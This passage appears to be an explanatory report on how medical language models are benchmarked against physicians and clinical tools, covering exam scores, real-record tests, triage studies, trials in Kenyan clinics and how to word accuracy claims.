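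DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than the average of the six physicians in 58 of the 60 cases, with a mean lead of 0.67 points. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 57 cases and GPT-5 in 55. The physicians' average is easier to beat than the best physician's score, but DeepSeek-R1 also outscored a mean of 5.7 of the six physicians per case, so it must have beaten all six in at least 39 cases. The leading models gained most on medical advice and on instructions for taking the medicine, where longer answers may have helped them.

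Three models built for Chinese medicine, BianCang, HuatuoGPT-2 and Huatuo, ranked lowest, below the physicians. BianCang diagnosed 42 of the 60 patients with the same lung disorder, including one with kidney disease and one with breast cancer that had spread. HuatuoGPT-2 prescribed the same formula in 32 cases. A version of BianCang had done well on LingLanMedBench's licensing questions, so exam knowledge evidently does not guarantee usable case reports. So much repetition could also come from a prompt format the model could not handle.

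These results are weak evidence against specialised training, since the two Huatuo models date from 2023 and the leading general models from 2025. BenCao, a version of GPT-4o adapted for TCM, beat the physicians in 46 cases. GPT-4o without the adaptation beat them in 50, though BenCao had the better average rank. The study's first author, who analysed the data, helped develop BenCao, which the paper declares as a competing interest. This could have affected BenCao's result but hardly explains DeepSeek-R1's lead.

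Models with high scores still wrote prescriptions that differed from the physicians'. Most of the leading general models used more herbs and a higher total dose than the physicians did. When both groups prescribed bupleurum root, the models' average dose was 7.6 grams higher, although they gave less of several other herbs. Some prescriptions contained expensive ingredients such as ginseng, or products from protected animals, such as pangolin scales.

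The researchers also reported invented content. Gemini 2.5 Pro added insomnia to a case of cough and prescribed a sedative herb for it. In a kidney case, GPT-5 added atrial fibrillation and a history of anticoagulant treatment. The paper contrasts these additions with what the physicians wrote, which is not enough to show that the models invented them. OpenAI's o3 also mentioned anticoagulants in the kidney case, so the record may have contained something that the physicians left out. The record is in the supplementary files. The paper doesn't give a rate of invented content for either models or physicians.

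### Limits of the 60-case study

Every record already contained the complete history, tongue and pulse findings, and test results. Someone else had done the examination, which is much of a TCM physician's work. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that text-only cases handicap physicians in this way. This handicap is a good reason not to call the result a test of clinical skill, but it doesn't invalidate a comparison of how well people and models interpret written records.

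Many of the physicians were poorly matched to their cases, even though they could state which cases they preferred. Eleven were paediatricians, but the youngest patient was 26. Another 18 specialised in acupuncture or tuina, a form of massage, and may write fewer herbal prescriptions than specialists in internal medicine. Six cases per physician are enough to estimate the average score of a large group, but too few to identify the best physicians and test whether a model can outscore them.

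The experts may also have recognised which answers came from the models. Gemini sometimes added "for reference only" or mixed English into its Chinese, and DeepSeek wrote dense explanations, while physicians usually wrote concise notes. The paper describes these differences but doesn't report checking whether the experts could guess the source. The five experts' averaged scores were consistent, with a reliability between 0.75 and 0.94 (1 is perfect), but they could have agreed because they all preferred fuller answers.

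### What "better than doctors" means

A result can depend on which doctors the model is compared with. In the radiation oncology study, the model's answer was at least as good as the experts' average on 54% of the questions and at least as good as the best expert's on 38%. It was better than all three experts' answers on only 4%. Dennstädt and colleagues found no significant difference in average quality, so it is fair to say that the model was as good as the experts on average, but not that it was as good as the best expert. For MedEvalArena, their benchmark of generated questions, Prem and colleagues compared physicians and models on 90 questions. They present the physicians' scores more cautiously, as a guide to difficulty and not as a test of which group is better.

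"Better than doctors on this test" means that a model had a higher average score than a particular group of doctors on particular items under particular conditions. For DeepSeek-R1, this would mean that five TCM experts preferred its reports on 60 complete written records to the average report by physicians from mixed specialties. That is an impressive result for a model from early 2025, and newer models may do better. The result does not show that DeepSeek-R1 can examine a patient, notice that something is missing from the history or prescribe safely.

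An average can also hide dangerous errors. Dose was one of nine equally weighted dimensions, so lowering its score from 5 to 1 would reduce a report's average by 0.44 points (4/9). Even if a model made such an error in every case, its average would fall by less than DeepSeek-R1's lead of 0.67 points. When the diabetes clinic compares its chatbot with the nurses and doctors who now answer patients' questions, it should therefore again count dangerous answers separately.

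## Comparing test scores with results on clinical records and real queries

To find out whether an exam score predicts how well a model does clinical work, a tester can give several models both the exam and a task closer to practice, such as answering questions that doctors have asked about real patients. The tester then checks whether, on both tests, the models rank in the same order and each model fails on the same topics.

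### Comparing orders and errors

Suppose the diabetes clinic picks 100 facts about medicines and tests each one twice, once with an exam question and once with a real patient's message that needs the same fact. The chatbot gets 80 exam questions and 65 messages right. It might answer 60 of the 80 messages correctly where it also got the exam question right (75%), but only 5 of the other 20 (25%). The clinic could then use the exam results to identify topics on which patients are likely to get bad advice. If the chatbot instead answered 52 of the 80 and 13 of the 20 correctly, both rates would be 65%, and the exam results would not help predict which messages it gets wrong.

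For the order of the models, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. The tester ranks the *n* models on both tests and takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. If there are no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

A correlation calculated from a few models is very uncertain. With ten models and a measured correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.9. With 50 models, it runs from about 0.4 to 0.75. Zhao and colleagues compared ten models' rankings on written clinical scenarios and on real laboratory reports, and found a correlation of 0.19 with an interval from −0.51 to 0.73, so the two rankings could be unrelated or quite similar. Their guideline questions were even less useful for ranking the models, because every model answered between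 311 and 318 of the 319 correctly and the ranking was therefore largely due to luck.

The correlation also depends on which models are compared. It will probably be high for a mix of tiny and leading models, because of the effect of model size that Kearns describes. But it may be low among models of similar ability, which are the ones a clinic usually has to choose between.

### MedQA questions matched with hospital notes

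Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) made this check on MedQA in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. They classed the correct answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis and found its code in a standard medical vocabulary. They then searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten progress notes where the doctor's assessment and plan contained that code. A question whose answer is gout, for example, would be paired with ten patients whose doctors had written gout in the plan. The models had to reach the doctor's decision without a list of options.

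The first three columns of figures in the table are from the paper. The last column is calculated from them, assuming every question had the same number of notes, and could be off by about four points because of rounding.

| Model | MedQA | Hospital notes | Notes, MedQA question right | Notes, MedQA question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
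| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Every model scored lower on the clinical notes than on MedQA, by between 6 and 43 points. Llama 3 rose from sixth place to first, and GPT-4 fell from second to sixth. The rank correlation in Alaa and colleagues' table is about −0.04, although they describe the correlation as modest. With only seven models, the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.7, so the study is too small to establish whether MedQA ranks models in the right order.

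GPT-4's result is particularly doubtful. It often gave no answer on the hospital notes, and its 71% on MedQA is 15 points below the score Singhal and colleagues listed for a version of the same model. The prompt or the way the researchers read its answers may have lowered its scores on both tests.

The models' errors on the exam and on the notes match more closely than their rankings do. In the last two columns, four of the seven models were about 30 points more accurate on notes when they had answered the matching MedQA question correctly than when they hadn't. For GPT-4 and Chimera Llama it made little difference. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer is a poor predictor, because each model's accuracy on notes whose question it got right differs little from its accuracy on all the notes. But the first group makes up a large part of the second, so the two figures can't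 differ much.

Matching questions to notes by their answers is also imprecise. A MedQA question might ask which drug caused a patient's cough, and the search would pair it with notes in which a doctor prescribed that drug for high blood pressure. Knowing the side effect would help little in choosing the treatment. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that matching by answer may be a poor measure of clinical similarity. They also found that MedQA has proportionally more questions about diagnosis and fewer about treatment than the notes do, and that the notes mention many more medical concepts, often irrelevant to the decision.

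They suggest that hospitals run such checks on their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data has to leave the hospital. A dozen hospitals testing the same 50 models would produce much firmer evidence than this first attempt.

### The analysis of 168 published studies

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 168 studies that other researchers had published from 2023 to early 2025. Each study had tested at least three models on a medical task, and together they provided 702 results for 85 models. Kim and Yoon then calculated how well each benchmark's ranking of the models matched the rankings in the studies.

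MedQA matched best, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.59. Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order on both tests minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.52. If there are no ties, that means the model with the higher MedQA score also did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs, where a coin toss would be right in 50%. The correlation varied a lot between types of task:

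| Type of task | Number of tasks | Correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 |
| Information extraction | 13 | 0.28 |

The individual rows are unreliable because the average task had only 3.6 models. With three models, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and two unrelated tests will have a correlation of 1 by chance one time in six.

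A bigger problem is that the analysis counts results from exams and quizzes as clinical performance. About 16% of the results came from board exams, 23% from quizzes and 39% from written cases, and two thirds used multiple-choice questions. Much of the 0.59 correlation therefore reflects how closely scores on one exam match scores on another. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 with tasks based on board exams but 0.54 with those based on written cases, so its correlation with work on real patients could well be lower than 0.59.

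Kim and Yoon looked for the scores of 138 models on nine medical benchmarks, but 42.4% of those scores did not exist. They used a program to estimate each missing score from the available ones. When they tested the program by hiding 10% of the known scores, its predictions were off by two points on average. That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to rank two good ones. When a study did not specify which version of a commercial model it used, Kim and Yoon assumed it was the most recent, which will sometimes have been wrong.

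The method also tends to blur differences between benchmarks, because its estimates for one benchmark depend on scores from the others. MedQA's lead over the next best benchmark (0.59 against 0.56) is too small to mean much.

### Knowledge tests, practice tests and MedHELM

Gong and colleagues classed 21 of the 39 benchmarks in their review as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. The scores they reported, 84–90% for knowledge and 45–69% for practice, are ranges of published results, not averages. The practice range draws on tests with quite different tasks, such as DiagnosisArena (46%), HealthBench (60%) and MedAgentBench (70%).

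Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness". The gap between exam and practice scores supports "insufficient" but is weaker evidence for "misleading", since a model that leads on the exam with 90% could also lead on the test of clinical practice with 60%. The exam would mislead someone choosing between models only if the models ranked differently on the two tests, and comparing score ranges can't show whether they do.

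Tests that use patient records vary in difficulty, depending on what the model has to do with the record. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that GPT-4 already scored above 90% on EHRNoteQA, a set of questions about hospital records. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites BRIDGE, a much broader test with 87 tasks from real clinical data in nine languages, on which even the strongest of 95 models were unreliable.

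*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) separates those tasks. With the help of 29 clinicians, the researchers listed 121 tasks in five categories, then tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on 37 benchmarks:

| Category | Example | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | Sorting patients' messages | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | Writing up a visit | 0.74–0.85 |
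| Clinical decision support | Listing possible diagnoses | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | Analysing trial data | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | Assigning billing codes | 0.53–0.63 |

Models did worst on administrative tasks, which few people would expect from exam scores. The hardest single benchmarks included calculating medical values from notes (MedCalc-Bench), writing database queries and choosing billing codes. MedCalc-Bench has many faulty reference answers, which probably explain part of the models' low scores on it. Models did best at extracting specific information from clinical notes.

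However, scores in different categories are not directly comparable, because three language models graded the free-text answers, while most other tasks had a fixed correct answer. Scores may have been higher for note writing than for billing partly because the grading was lenient. The graders' agreement with clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, slightly above the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.43).

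MedHELM gives mixed evidence on whether exams rank models correctly. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini were among the leaders on both exam-style questions and clinical documentation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the leaders only on the exam questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only on documentation.

The paper also reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on general leaderboards to the 44th on medical tasks. That drop looks exaggerated, because a good model's percentile can fall a long way when weaker models are left out. The medical comparison covered only nine models, all fairly strong, so the 44th percentile meant sixth place. The general leaderboards seem to have included many more models.

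### General models and specialised clinical tools

Rankings matter most to buyers, such as a hospital choosing between a general model like GPT or Claude and a tool built for clinicians. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are two such tools, and both look up medical sources before they answer. MedQA scores no longer help much with that choice. TechTarget reports that a model from OpenEvidence correctly answered all 660 MedQA questions in a recent test, while Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored above 99%, so at most six questions separated the four.

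*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two tools with three general models on 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, and the general models scored higher. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026, with newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and a third test, which the researchers added in response to reviewers.

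In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer pointed out that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so their questions might have been in the general models' training data. OpenAI also made HealthBench, the grader and one of the leading models. The same reviewer thought it unfair to test reference tools on free-form questions they were not designed for, and to use them through a browser while using the general models through programming interfaces. Another reviewer noted that the tools are meant for professionals, so scoring them on communication with patients might be unfair.

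In reply, the researchers replaced the single grader with a panel of three models, which only partly solved the problem because these were the same three models they were testing. They said that the clinical tools had no public programming interface and that the makers of some such tools advertise their own MedQA-style scores. They also dropped their statistical comparison of the two groups, because two tools and three models are too few to represent all systems of each kind.

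Their main answer was the new test. They took 100 questions that clinicians had put to a private GPT service at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, during ordinary work. These had never been public, so contamination is very unlikely. Twelve physicians, who did not know which system had written which answer, rated correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4, with three physicians for each answer. Google's AI Overview took part as well:

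| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They agreed poorly on individual answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20), though their ratings were usually within a point of each other. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful or invented content. OpenEvidence's lowest score was 2.84, for clarity.

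UpToDate did not answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1–3% for the general models and OpenEvidence. If each refusal was rated 1, the minimum, UpToDate's other answers must have averaged about 3.7, as high as Gemini's. A hospital that wants a tool to give no answer when it has no good source might then choose a different tool from a hospital that wants an answer every time.

The reviewer who had raised most of the objections replied that the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence and HealthBench should be supplementary. That seems right, but the ratings are also biased, because the questions came from people who had chosen to ask a general chatbot and may have phrased their questions to suit it.

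Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the opposite result with questions from OpenEvidence's own users. 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions in their specialty without knowing which tool wrote them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points. The difference was about −2 points for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and −21 for GPT-5.5, whose answers were usually shorter. OpenEvidence still led, by a smaller margin, among physicians without an account there and on questions from HealthBench (14 points).

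Both studies involve possible conflicts of interest. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the *Nature Medicine* paper, claiming that its authors had wanted access to OpenEvidence's system for a competing product. The senior author stands by the study and says the team disclosed its interests as the journal required. OpenEvidence helped collect the data for Feng and colleagues' study and paid the physicians, although none of the authors work for the company.

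The clinical tools also did better on questions from a third source. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real written consultations between doctors and specialists, with 1,000 variants. Experts had rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Four clinical tools that search medical sources made fewer potentially harmful errors than the leading general models. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. Most of these errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases.

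The evidence on real cases therefore leans towards the specialised tools, but not by enough to settle which tool a particular hospital should choose. A hospital would do better to collect 100 of its own clinicians' questions, including some they now take to a colleague instead of a chatbot, and have its doctors rate the answers. Language models may be unreliable raters. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same pairs of answers, its rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the physicians', partly because it favoured its own answers.

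### When a low exam score is enough to reject a model

Exam scores predict some later results. In Kim and Yoon's analysis, MedQA scores predicted fairly well how models would rank on questions about treatment, diagnosis and clinical knowledge. Alaa and colleagues cite similar research on doctors, which examines how their licensing scores relate to their later professional success.

A low score is often more informative than a high one, because clinical work requires knowledge and much else. In the hospital-note study, models that had missed an exam question got only 9% to 41% of the matching notes right. Even the best model got only 56% right when it had answered the exam question correctly. Zhao and colleagues' ten models all scored at least 97.5% on guideline questions, but they earned only 18% to 45% of the points on real laboratory reports. They lost some of those points for failing to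 name a source, which the prompt had not requested, but that hardly explains why one model earned more than twice as many points as another.

A model with a low score is unsuitable only for work that depends on the knowledge it lacks. MedHELM included three small models that scored between 19% and 41% on Medbullets, a set of exam-style questions, and below 10% on medical calculations. They were unfit to advise on treatment but did reasonably well on some writing tasks. In Kim and Yoon's analysis, performance on information extraction was the least related to MedQA scores, so a hospital that only wants drug names copied from letters shouldn't reject a model for failing an exam.

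After ruling out formatting failures, the diabetes clinic could reject any model that repeatedly gets basic questions about insulin or kidney disease wrong. Its pharmacists could then rate only the remaining models' answers to real messages.

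## Testing with patients and clinicians, and wording the claim

A chatbot's advice helps only if the patient mentions the facts that matter, understands the reply and follows it. Suppose the diabetes clinic wants patients who are vomiting to stop taking metformin until they recover. If 80% of these patients mention the vomiting, the chatbot gives them the right advice 95% of the time, and 70% of those who get it follow it, then 53% stop the drug because of the chatbot (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70). A chatbot that was always right would raise this to 56%. A written test measures only the 95%, because the question already mentions the vomiting and nobody has to act on the answer.

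### Members of the public using a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested these steps together, up to the point where a person decides what to do. In 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

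Each participant worked through one or two of ten invented scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models:

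| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models did worse than the models alone. In all three groups, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that it named one in a little under half of its responses.

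In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. When a model did mention a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. Only 34% of the conditions that the models mentioned were relevant, so participants had to pick them out from the rest. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

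Tests without human participants did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with language models playing the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. Ten scenarios are too few to measure well how simulated and real users' performance is related, but the result is a good reason not to rely on simulated patients alone.

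All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. The participants were not ill and received only £2.25 each, so they may have made less effort than someone with a real headache. But the control group worked under the same conditions, so low effort doesn't easily explain why the models gave people no advantage over their usual sources.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

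OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with symptoms and history only and one with measurements such as blood results. They presented each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had made a misleading comment, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. For each of the 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

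ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%, which means it recommended less urgent care than the three physicians who set the reference answers. All 64 responses came from just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The study's supplementary file gives the results for these and for four textbook emergencies that the researchers tested separately:

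| Emergency | Under-triaged, with measurements | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The 52% error rate would have been 17% (33 of 192) if the researchers had included the textbook emergencies. It therefore doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, although the system's repeated failure on the asthma case is worrying. ChatGPT Health also recommended too much care in 65% of responses to cases that patients could monitor at home. A needless appointment usually does far less harm than a missed emergency, so testers should report the two kinds of error separately, as this study does.

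The prompt required a single letter and told the chatbot to choose one even if it would normally ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six newer or larger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the variations in race, sex and the rest. They tried four formats:

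| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, asthma and ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but emergency under-triage ranged from 17% to 50%. In the condition with patient-worded prompts and free-text answers, every answer scored as under-triage was put in the category for seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a home blood test was abnormal or couldn't be done. Two language models had to convert this advice into one letter representing a triage category. In a real conversation, the patient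 could do the test and report the result, and the chatbot could change its advice.

When the asthma case described only symptoms, the six models failed to recommend the emergency department in most runs under every format, so format alone does not explain the failures. A physician who checked a sample of the answers doubted that this patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed to go there, so the dispute is partly about whether the reference answer is right. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their figures cannot replace the original ones.

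Ramaswamy and colleagues also report a finding that depends less on judgments about the right triage level. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Such results do not make the patient safer, so the banner should have appeared either way.

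Later models still make dangerous triage errors on other questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Patients cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to spot such errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time.

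### Clinicians using a model with real patients

Having a clinician check the advice removes some errors but not all. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers a tool that commented on clinicians' notes in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics in 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found that the tool's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of them. Quoting only that figure would leave out both the harm and the benefit they found. The tool made actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 records, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that the final version fully removed.

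Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool called AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinician types, and interrupts only when it detects a serious problem. The study covered 39,849 visits, and about half of the clinicians had the tool. Independent physicians rated the notes and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7 fewer per 100 visits). In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Several of the researchers work for Penda Health or OpenAI.

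*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better when clinicians in the same network used almost the same tool. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned trip to hospital or a missed diagnosis.

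Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with AI while the adjusted odds were lower, perhaps because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and only 9% of the control group. If treatment failed more often there for other reasons, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Neither result shows a clear effect on patients. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but could easily miss a smaller benefit.

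The notes did improve. Reviewers had 1.74 times the odds of finding an appropriate diagnosis in the AI group's notes, and 1.71 times the odds of finding an appropriate treatment plan. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the improvement may partly reflect better writing rather than better care. Clinicians also ignored the advice in 23% of the 1,000 most serious alerts that experts reviewed, which limits both the good and the harm that a model can do.

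A smaller trial had more favourable results. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, used the records of 107 past patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Nine general cardiologists took part, and two of them assessed each patient, one with help from Google's AMIE system and one without. Heart specialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE:

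| Specialists' judgement | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 46.7% | 32.7% |
| Contained a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Left out important content | 17.8% | 37.4% |

Eleven fewer assessments with significant errors per 100 patients is a large improvement, but the result comes from only nine cardiologists, and nobody used these assessments to treat a patient. The cardiologists also reported that AMIE had probably invented something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. This trial is consistent with the Kenyan one, because O'Sullivan and colleagues measured the quality of written assessments, which also improved in Kenya, while the Kenyan trial's main outcome was what happened to patients.

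Trials like these are rare. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, which compared models with 60 TCM physicians, cites a systematic review that found 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data and 19 were prospective randomised trials.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

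The table shows the strongest sentence that the diabetes clinic could write after each kind of test. The results are invented.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Exam score | "The chatbot answered 90% of 300 exam questions about diabetes medicines correctly (95% interval 86% to 93%)." |
| Altered-question test | "When we changed one fact that should change the advice, the chatbot answered both versions correctly in 82 of 100 pairs." |
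| Real records | "Our pharmacists judged 4 of the chatbot's answers to 200 past messages from our patients to be dangerous." |
| Supervised use | "Over three months, pharmacists checked 1,000 draft replies before sending them and corrected 12 dangerous errors." |
| Randomised trial | "Among 2,000 of our patients, access to the chatbot reduced severe low blood sugar over six months from 5% to 3% (95% interval for the reduction 0.3 to 3.7 points)." |

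Only the last sentence is a claim that the chatbot improved anyone's health. The clinic would still need the other tests, because even a trial of 2,000 patients may include few who are pregnant or have severe kidney disease. Written questions can cover those patients without putting them at risk. A study like Bean and colleagues' would come between the test on real records and supervised use. It could support a sentence about how well people choose what to do in invented cases, but not about what they do when they are ill.

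Published claims often go beyond the evidence by leaving out what the researchers tested. The news headline *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study* refers to medical emergencies in general, but the result came from two scenarios. A more accurate headline would name the two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis.

The word "safe" needs particular care. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary of the Kenyan trial, but write in their discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. "Reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool" would be more accurate. Small safety checks have the same problem. Before its larger studies, Penda Health audited 100 uses of an earlier version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice, but that result is compatible with a true rate of unsafe advice of almost 4%.

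### Reporting guidelines and a disputed accuracy claim

Reporting guidelines list the details that readers need to judge such sentences. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models in general, including how researchers report their prompts. DECIDE-AI covers early, small-scale use in live care, and reports that follow it should describe how people actually used the system and what errors and harms occurred. CONSORT-AI, which Agweyu and colleagues followed, covers randomised trials. Trial reports should give the system's version, how the system received its information, how its output influenced decisions, and an analysis of its errors.

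Following a guideline makes mistakes easier to find, though it does not make a result correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues cited TRIPOD-LLM and published their prompts, vignettes and responses. They had not tested whether other prompts would change the results, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues were able to use the published materials to do so within weeks.

Companies that sell medical AI can face legal action over accuracy figures. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. The press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, alleges that Pieces made false and misleading statements about accuracy and safety while at least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data. According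 to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG over Product Safety*, the disputed claim was an error rate of under 1 in 100,000. Pieces agreed to disclose known risks of error and to explain what its metrics mean and how it calculates them. Healthcare Dive reports that the settlement involved no payment and that Pieces denies wrongdoing and stands by its error rate, so the settlement doesn't establish whether the figure was wrong.

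A rate that low would be very hard to demonstrate. To support the claim with 95% confidence, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no errors, because a product that made an error in exactly 1 in 100,000 summaries would still have a 5% chance of producing 300,000 without one. The figure also means little without a unit. One error per 100,000 words would be one in every 200 summaries of 500 words, and a busy hospital could produce 200 summaries in a day.
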